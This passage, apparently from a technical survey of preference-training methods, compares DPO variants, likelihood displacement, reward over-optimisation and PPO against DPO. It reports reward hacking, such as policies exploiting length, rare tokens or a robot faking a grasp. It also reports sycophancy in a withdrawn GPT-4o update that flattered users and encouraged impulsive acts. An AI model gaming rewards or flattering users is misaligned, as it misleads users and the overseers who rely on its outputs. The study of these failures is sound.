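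PPO can also go wrong here, because its reward model may not have been trained on any response like C. But when the policy generates C during training, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. DPO on a fixed dataset has no such check. The same problem may be why summaries grew longer when Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human choices, though they used a different loss.

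Yuda Song and others argued in 2024 that DPO needs a reference policy with good coverage, meaning that it gives a reasonable probability to every response the trained policy might favour. Good coverage is not always enough. Gopalan and colleagues note that their one-parameter example meets this condition, since each response starts with a probability of one third, but DPO still makes the best response less likely. Collecting fresh responses from the current policy does not always help. Shi and colleagues prove that when the policy cannot represent the best solution, DPO can remain worse than RLHF even with a sampling scheme designed to bring the two closer together.

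## Variants of the direct loss

DPO's loss is a short formula that is easy to modify, and researchers have published many variants. The best known are IPO, which changes the shape of the loss; KTO, which changes the data required; and ORPO and SimPO, which remove the reference policy.

In this section, a is the log-ratio of the chosen response, log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)], and b is the log-ratio of the rejected one. The DPO loss is −log σ(β · (a − b)).

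### IPO and the pair with unanimous labels

Suppose annotators always prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry model can predict a 100% win rate only if the gap between the rewards is infinite, and the best policy then never gives answer B, whatever the value of β. DPO pushes the policy toward the same result, because increasing a − b always lowers its loss. With β at 0.1, the loss is 0.31 when a − b is 10, 0.05 when it is 30 and 0.00005 when it is 100. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty gets weaker as the labels get closer to certain.

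Labels can look certain even when people disagree. If 80% of people would pick A, three annotators will all pick it about half the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous.

A separate reward model gives some protection against overfitting, because developers regularise it and it does not fit every label perfectly. Its rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it loses this protection.

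Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to the log-odds scale. They wrote a general objective that maximises the average of Ψ(probability that y beats y′), minus β times the KL divergence, where Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and choices follow Bradley-Terry, this objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO. But on that scale, raising a win rate from 98% to 99% counts for as much as raising one from 50% to 67%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the win probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. The resulting loss is

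(a − b − 1/(2β))²

When β is 0.1, IPO's target for a − b is 5, so a gap of 10 gives the same loss as a gap of 0. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and everyone prefers A, IPO gives A a probability of 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.993 when β is 0.1. DPO drives that probability to 1 for both values of β.

IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption but still gives each response a single score, its average win rate against the responses in the data. This score is again the Borda count, so IPO would also favour B in the earlier example where 60% of annotators ranked A first.

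The original experiments used toy problems with three or four possible actions and no language model. DPO put all its probability on the winning action at every β tested, but only after 18,000 training steps on three comparisons. Training runs for language models usually stop much earlier, which also limits the gap between the probabilities of winning and losing responses.

IPO scored lower than DPO in a later test on language models. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared ten methods, including plain supervised fine-tuning, on two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. One was a base model they had fine-tuned themselves, and the other was the developer's instruction-tuned release. IPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 11.8% with the base model and 20.3% with the released one, compared with 15.1% and 26.8% for DPO.

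### KTO and single answers

DPO and IPO need two answers to the same prompt, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer is cheaper to collect. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such data. If h is the answer's log-ratio, the loss in its default form is

1 − σ(β · (h − z)) for a good answer, and 1 − σ(β · (z − h)) for a bad one

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. The theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and care less about each further step away from it. In the KTO loss, the reference point is z, an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. If training makes good answers more probable in a crude way that also increases the divergence, z rises too and the loss barely improves.

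Calculating z exactly would require sampling from the policy. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched answers, and sets the average to zero if it is negative. This estimate is biased, but removing z lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

Unlike DPO, KTO also learns little from answers that the policy gets badly wrong. When the implicit reward is on the wrong side by 3, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.95, close to its maximum. KTO's weight is 0.05, down from a peak of 0.25 when the implicit reward h equals the reference point z. The low weight helps when the label is a mistake, but hurts when the label is right and the answer is hard to learn.

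Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single answers, labelling each chosen answer good and each rejected one bad. They found that KTO trained on these labels matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where a fine-tuned Mistral model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. Even with one answer per prompt, KTO reached 50.0%. Scores for general knowledge and programming hardly changed.

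The method also worked when good answers were much scarcer than bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good answers when training Llama 7B and gave the rest more weight, and the resulting model still outperformed one trained with DPO. This is an advantage for developers whose users give feedback mostly when they are dissatisfied.

Meng and colleagues found that KTO did slightly worse than DPO on chat, scoring 13.1% when trained from the base model and 24.5% when trained from the released one. The two papers used different benchmarks, so KTO may well be better than DPO at mathematics but not at chat.

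### ORPO and SimPO, without a reference policy

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, needs no reference policy and merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, argue that supervised fine-tuning needs only a minor penalty on the disfavoured style. Let ℓ be a response's average log-probability per token, so that p = exp(ℓ) is a typical token probability. The loss is

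−ℓ(chosen) − λ · log σ( log[p(chosen) / (1 − p(chosen))] − log[p(rejected) / (1 − p(rejected))] )

The first term is ordinary supervised training on the chosen response. The second compares the odds of the two responses. If p is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the second term is 0.51 times λ.

A Mistral 7B model trained this way on UltraFeedback scored up to 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, higher than released models such as Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, including some larger models. Those models also differed in their data and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

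Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested whether merging the two stages helps. Using Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback, they got a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% with the original ORPO. When they ran supervised fine-tuning first and then used only the second term of the loss, the win rate rose to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. Removing the reference policy therefore did little harm, but training in a single stage, ORPO's main selling point, lowered the win rate by more than nine points.

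Meng and colleagues designed SimPO (simple preference optimisation) to fix a mismatch in DPO. DPO trains a ratio of two policies' probabilities, but the reference policy plays no part when the finished model writes text. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO compares these averages directly:

−log σ( β · (ℓ(chosen) − ℓ(rejected)) − γ )

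Averaging the log-probability over tokens matters because the total falls with every extra token. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 100-token response totals −100 and a 200-token one −200, although their averages are equal. If the loss uses totals, training has to inflate the probability of long chosen responses to rank them above short rejected ones. Meng and colleagues found that this led to longer and worse text.

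SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, as RRHF had already done, and multiplies this by β. It puts the scores into the Bradley-Terry loss and subtracts a margin γ from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Llama 2's reward models also used a margin, but it varied between pairs, while SimPO's is the same for every pair. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss falls to 0.69, DPO's starting value, only when the chosen response's average log-probability is 0.5 higher than the rejected response's.

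SimPO has no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues say that a low learning rate and varied data kept the divergence small anyway, so the developer has to ensure both. SimPO beat DPO by 6.4 points when training started from the base Mistral model and by 5.3 when it started from the released one. Applied to Google's Gemma 2 9B, with a stronger reward model labelling the pairs, SimPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4% and its Chatbot Arena rank from 36th to 25th.

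The table compares the five losses. The win rates are the length-controlled figures that Meng and colleagues report for Mistral 7B, where supervised fine-tuning alone scored 8.4% and the released model scored 17.1%.

| Method | Loss | Data | Reference policy | From base model | From released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β · (a − b)) | pairs | yes | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| IPO | (a − b − 1/(2β))² | pairs | yes | 11.8% | 20.3% |
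| KTO | 1 − σ(±β · (h − z)), plus for good answers and minus for bad | single answers | yes | 13.1% | 24.5% |
| ORPO | supervised loss + λ · (−log σ(difference in log-odds)) | pairs | no | 14.7% | 24.5% |
| SimPO | −log σ(β · (ℓ(chosen) − ℓ(rejected)) − γ) | pairs | no | 21.5% | 32.1% |

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall while both responses become less probable. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, log-ratios of +2 and −1 gave a loss of 0.55. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 give a lower loss, 0.47, even though the chosen response is about 150 times less probable than before and the rejected one about 22,000 times.

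DPO can make the chosen response less probable, even though each update pushes that response up. Responses share parameters in a neural network, so lowering the probability of a rejected response can also lower the probability of a similar chosen one. If every response had its own parameter, a small DPO update would always make the chosen response more probable.

Suppose a policy has a single parameter, θ, that controls how strongly it refuses a dangerous request. It can comply, refuse briefly or refuse with a long lecture, with probabilities proportional to 1, exp(θ) and exp(2θ). The reference policy has θ = 0, which gives each response a probability of one third. Annotators see only the two refusals and prefer the brief one. DPO can make the brief refusal more likely relative to the lecture only by lowering θ, which also makes compliance more likely. At θ = −2, the probability is 0.02 for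 the lecture, 0.12 for the brief refusal and 0.87 for compliance. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.60, but the policy now usually complies, which no annotator chose.

Noam Razin and others called this effect likelihood displacement in a 2024 paper. Lambert cites the paper among studies suggesting that the lost probability goes to behaviour the preference data do not cover. He says the effect's practical impact is not well known, but that it may help explain why online methods can outperform ordinary DPO.

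Training can be right to lower the chosen response's probability. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, people prefer B to A, but the best policy makes B slightly less probable than the reference policy does because C is better than both. The risk is that the probability moves to a worse response that the dataset does not cover.

IPO still allows the chosen response to become less likely, because its loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios. With β at 0.1, the target difference is 5, so log-ratios of −5 and −10 give zero loss. SimPO's loss also depends only on a difference between the two responses' scores. KTO does penalise the fall, because it scores each response separately. With the same β and z at zero, its loss on a good response rises from 0.50 to 0.62 when the log-ratio drops from 0 to −5. ORPO's supervised term also counters the fall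 by raising the probability of the chosen response.

Among the remedies designed for DPO, Lambert mentions AlphaPO, which changes the shape of the reward, and Cal-DPO, which gives each log-ratio its own target. Cal-DPO adds two terms to a DPO-style loss:

(a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, the target log-ratios are +5 and −5. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 give a loss of 125, compared with 25 for +2 and −1, so the ranking of the two outcomes is reversed. A lower learning rate may also help. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that when the rate is too high, the implicit rewards of good answers fall along with those of bad ones.

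### Tuning every loss equally

Many comparisons of these methods are unfair. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) reports that SimPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO all worked on emotional-support conversations and that some beat DPO. But it tuned only β and the parameters specific to each method, and kept DPO's general training settings for the rest. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO's best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, so settings chosen for one method can easily handicap another. According to *ConfPO* (2025), many variants show no consistent gain over DPO, though SimPO is an exception.

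Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a more careful comparison of eight losses. They started every method from a supervised fine-tuned model and searched over at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They added a β to ORPO and to a similar loss, ASFT, neither of which originally had one.

On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, all eight methods performed similarly, winning between 87.2% and 92.6% of comparisons. Adding and tuning β had improved ASFT by 43.4 points on this task, about eight times the gap between the best and worst methods. A researcher who tuned a new loss carefully and left the other methods at their defaults could easily have reported a large improvement that came mostly from tuning.

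Differences did appear on general instructions with larger models, but they followed a distinction that the original papers had hardly discussed. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO's preference term are pairwise, so they depend on the difference between the two responses' scores. Cal-DPO, ASFT and two other losses, NCA and APO-Zero, are pointwise, so they push each score up or down separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods won 19.0 to 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical requests, and the pointwise methods won 13.5 to 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gives the largest gap. The same pattern appeared with Mistral 7B, but not clearly with the smaller Llama model.

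Using the log-ratio rather than the odds made no consistent difference. The ranking of the pairwise methods also changed with the model and benchmark. IPO had trailed DPO by more than three points when Meng and colleagues trained the base Mistral model, but here it had the best length-controlled win rate on Mistral, while SimPO led on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues had tuned their methods too, so even careful tuning does not settle the ranking.

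Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity. Once a model has ranked a pair correctly, a pointwise loss still pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, which can also shift all the scores for that prompt together. A pairwise loss is unaffected by such shifts, which leaves more capacity for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. On an easy task the model has enough capacity for either loss, and on a very hard one neither works well, which would explain why the gap between them appears only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Their small controlled experiments support this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis.

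Cal-DPO limits likelihood displacement by giving each response its own target, which also makes it pointwise, and it did worse than plain DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. This suggests that limiting displacement this way lowers win rates. It doesn't show that displacement is unimportant, because win rates from a GPT-4 judge may miss the harm it does, especially on dangerous requests.

The comparison left out KTO and covered only fixed datasets of pairs. The choice of loss still matters a great deal for a developer who has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because the pairwise losses can't be used directly on it. For developers who have pairs, Lambert considers the algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data. The figures from Meng and colleagues are consistent with his view. Switching from DPO to SimPO gained 5 to 6 points, whereas starting from the released Mistral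 model and training on fresh responses from it gained 11 to 12 points with either loss.

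## Over-optimisation of a learned reward

All the methods so far train a policy to score well on an estimated reward. Over-optimisation occurs when this learned reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, as happened with Ibarz's Atari agents when the reward model was frozen. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

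### Overfitting and wrongly specified tasks

A model overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same kind, which a held-out test set will reveal. A reward model can pass that test and still be vulnerable to over-optimisation, because the policy changes during training and begins to write responses unlike any in the test set. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives typical results, such as long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to score well. It calls this a problem of measurement, not generalisation. The distinction is not sharp, however, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the measure is the score on a finite sample.

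If the task is wrongly specified, the labels favour the wrong behaviour. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A perfect model of the annotators' choices would have rewarded the same behaviour, so collecting more of them would not have helped.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to judge responses from many stages of many training runs, which would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as chosen. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a policy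 against each proxy and tracked how the gold reward changed.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This leaves the policy's parameters alone, but the picked responses follow a different distribution from the policy's usual ones. The divergence between the two is

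KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0 for n = 1, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the starting policy have an average gold reward of zero. The gold reward R followed these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d · (α − η · d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − η · log d)

Here α and η are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. (The paper writes β for η, but β already stands for the weight of the KL penalty.)

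The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2ηd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2η), where it equals α²/(4η). With the invented values α = 1 and η = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. This is a divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 responses. The gold reward is 0.83 for the best of 10, 1.00 at the peak, 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/η − 1), where the gold reward is η · d.

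Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. They chose it by trying several forms, and it can't hold near the start of training because its slope there is infinite.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 above average on the proxy is, on average, 1 above average in gold reward. Half the apparent gain is noise, but the gold reward still rises with the proxy reward on average. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding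 length beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of η to errors of this kind.

Larger proxies had a smaller η. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

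PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain, so divergence alone is a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty to PPO worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy reward was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy reward (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold reward (−0.34 against 0.48). The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model's scores for riddles are evidently imperfect. The experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, not any gap between the labels and what people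 want. The proxy and gold models may also share some errors, in which case over-optimisation against real human preferences could be worse.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion on up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed, the largest possible gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

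√min(log M, K)

The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their results. Their theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of 2M draws. The expected maximum grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

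Ignoring constants, increasing the dataset from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by only about 25%. The useful divergence rises by 1 each time the dataset grows 2.7-fold. The formula's close fit to real reward models is slightly surprising, because they can generalise from one response to similar ones, which the theory assumes they cannot do.

### Direct methods over-optimise too

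In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, although DPO has no separate reward model and, with a fixed dataset, generates no new responses for one to score wrongly. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses with seven values of β each. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with summaries from the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the divergence and then fell.

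When β was low, most runs of the largest model did best within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. Training had not yet repeated any preference pair, so memorising repeated pairs could not have caused the decline. The smallest models over-optimised almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other losses did, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation. This supports the argument behind IPO that DPO's loss enforces the KL penalty too weakly.

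The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the formula did. The data therefore support a peak but don't show which formula is right. Individual win rates are noisy, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points from 256 prompts each. But the pattern held for all three losses, and it held again when Rafailov and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data.

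They attribute this to the loss, which, as described earlier, leaves the probability of responses outside the dataset largely undetermined. To test this, they used a single preference between two sequences to train a small network that picked one of three actions at each step. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, with similar trends at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

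The usual training statistics are poor indicators of over-optimisation. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward showed any clear relationship with the win rate. The chosen summaries became less probable during training, while the win rate rose at first and fell only later. Developers therefore have to sample responses during training and have them judged to know when to stop.

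### Longer answers

Excess length is one of the easiest exploits to spot. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Ryan Park and others reported in 2024 that DPO models kept writing longer responses after their win rate stopped improving.

Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length alone predicted its implicit reward better in smaller models and in models kept closer to the reference policy. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or one that can't move far from the reference policy, relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen responses from rejected ones. If so, a strong KL penalty could make a policy depend more on length.

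Adding a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model improved its length-adjusted win rates. But the model still over-optimised, possibly more than before, and it did worse than the uncorrected model for part of the range.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and could see by 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

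OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure qualities such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably added to the problem because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's account does not separate the effects of the changes, so it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed.

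The model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the users' response. The user trial was a weak check on the new reward signal because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

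The GPT-4o case looks more like a wrongly specified task than the over-optimisation in Gao's experiments. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, even a perfect model of their feedback will reward flattery, so a larger reward model trained on the same feedback would not have solved the problem. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

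### What the remedies achieve

Developers can limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, or they can improve the reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends both, because less optimisation does not fix an unreliable reward, and even an improved reward fails if it is optimised hard enough.

Fresh labels improve the reward model on the kinds of output the policy currently produces. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that splitting a training run into k equal rounds, and training a new reward model before each one, raises the final gold reward by η · d · log k. At the distance where a single round would have peaked, this is a gain of 69% for two rounds and 139% for four, whatever the values of α and η. The prediction assumes that these constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers did not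 test it, and it must fail at some point because the predicted gain grows without limit as k increases. The measured evidence is more modest. For example, Ziegler's summarisers with continuing feedback had a win rate of about 65%.

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose which clips to show people, but a developer can also use it to decide when not to trust a high reward. Suppose three models give an ordinary answer rewards of 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1, and a strange one 4.0, 0.5 and 1.0. The first model alone would favour the strange answer. If the developer uses the lowest of the three rewards, the ordinary answer wins by 1.9 to 0.5. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Thomas Coste and others and by Jacob Eisenstein and others as evidence that ensembles can help, though Eisenstein and others state in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but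 do not eliminate reward hacking". Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. For example, if longer answers usually win in the training data, every model may overrate length.

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) try to stop the reward model from learning such shortcuts. Before training, they make copies of each chosen response with the same content but plainer formatting, less padding or a different tone. During training, they check how much the chosen response's lead over the rejected one changes when a copy replaces it. If the lead shrinks from 1.2 to 0.7, the pair counts half as much in the Bradley-Terry loss. A pair counts even less if the copy loses to the rejected response, but it always keeps at least a tenth of its normal weight.

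On the hard section of RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide to quality, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter reward model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model went from being misled by style to doing no better than chance. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 38.5%. They did not train a policy against these reward models, so the effect on over-optimisation is unknown.

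Fixing one shortcut may also lead the policy to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias shifts the optimisation pressure to others. This would fit the over-optimisation that continued after Rafailov's length correction. Developers who correct for length should also check for changes in tone, formatting and flattery, and a preference model that gives each response several numbers could make these easier to monitor separately.

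## Separate reward models and direct methods compared

Over-optimisation affects both PPO and DPO, so it is no reason to prefer either. Rafailov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that DPO performs about as well as PPO or better. If that holds in general, developers can drop the reward model and stop generating responses during training. Most later comparisons have favoured PPO, though sometimes by less than one point.

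These comparisons are hard to interpret because PPO and DPO differ in two ways at once. PPO learns from the explicit reward of a separate model and trains online, while DPO relies on its implicit reward and normally trains offline. Other combinations are possible:

| | Fixed responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit reward** | the main version of SLiC-HF | PPO, online DPO |
| **Implicit reward** | DPO | iterative DPO in which the policy's own implicit reward picks the winners |

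### DPO on fresh responses

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure, which repeats at every training step:

1. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
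4. The DPO loss updates the policy on these new pairs.

Iterative DPO works in rounds. In each round, the policy answers a large set of prompts, a reward model labels the answers, and DPO trains the policy on the labelled answers. The policy from one round often becomes the reference policy for the next.

Both methods usually need a reward model again, but not PPO's value network. They also discard some of the reward model's information, because the loss uses only which responses scored highest and lowest. A tiny difference in reward can therefore affect training as much as a large one, as it can in GRPO.

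### PPO against DPO

ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO, yet DPO often did better on academic benchmarks. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) traced part of this discrepancy to how researchers ran PPO. They trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems. The supervised model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts, and basic PPO with small batches reduced this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference policy towards the trained policy raised it to 44.4%. Anyone who compared DPO with basic PPO would have concluded that PPO makes the model worse.

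With these improvements, PPO beat DPO on most measures. The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on dialogue and safety, and for Code Llama 34B on programming.

| Test | Supervised model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data, score from an independent reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
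| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContest, harder programming problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On dialogue, iterative DPO closed nearly two thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared responses directly, it preferred PPO to DPO in 42% of cases and DPO to PPO in 30%. PPO had only a small lead over iterative DPO, preferred in 36% of cases to iterative DPO's 28%.

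The safety results show how sensitive DPO is to a mismatch between the policy and the data. When Xu and colleagues ran DPO on a model fine-tuned on general instructions, only 55.4% of its responses were safe. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and then removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without any of these steps. Iterative DPO was just as safe after four rounds, but it scored lower on helpfulness than the supervised model, while PPO scored much higher.

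The programming results, though they look the most dramatic, are poor evidence about learned rewards because test cases judged the programs. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. Iterative DPO used the same tests to label its pairs, so bad labels can't explain why it did worse than the supervised model. One possible cause is that the policy often failed to write any correct program for an APPS problem. Xu and colleagues then used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, which made the pair partly offline again. On CodeContest, the model wrote meaningless code after ordinary DPO, and its score fell from 15.2% to zero, which looks more like a failed training run than a measure of what DPO can do.

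Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used learned rewards throughout and found a much smaller gap. They trained the supervised version of Tülu 2 13B with each method on five preference datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Its mean lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant.

This average combines larger differences that partly cancel out. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher on safety, but that lead came from one dataset, the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors. Training on those votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, DPO was very slightly safer on average.

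The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With datasets of equal size, switching from preferences from the question-and-answer site StackExchange to UltraFeedback raised DPO's average score by 4.3 points, about six times PPO's mean lead over DPO. Across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the supervised model, so some preference data made the model worse.

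A separate reward model can be larger than the policy, but the extra size helped only slightly. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the PPO policy's average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 53% to 58%. Adding more varied training data raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average of the policy trained with it fell slightly, to 61.6.

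PPO can also learn from prompts that have no preference data, because the reward model can score any response the policy generates. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62% with prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Mixing mathematics and coding prompts into general training did not improve the overall average.

### One loss, online and offline

Neither of these studies can show whether PPO's advantage comes from fresh responses, the explicit reward or the algorithm. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in algorithm by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human labellers with a large "gold" model, which labelled four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations.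 The gold model had 11 billion parameters, and most of the policies had 770 million.

The offline policies trained directly on the gold labels. Online training used a smaller preference model, fitted to those labels, to judge fresh responses. The offline policies therefore had better labels, and only their settings were tuned on every dataset. Online training still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same divergence from the starting policy. Its lead was clearest for summaries and helpfulness.

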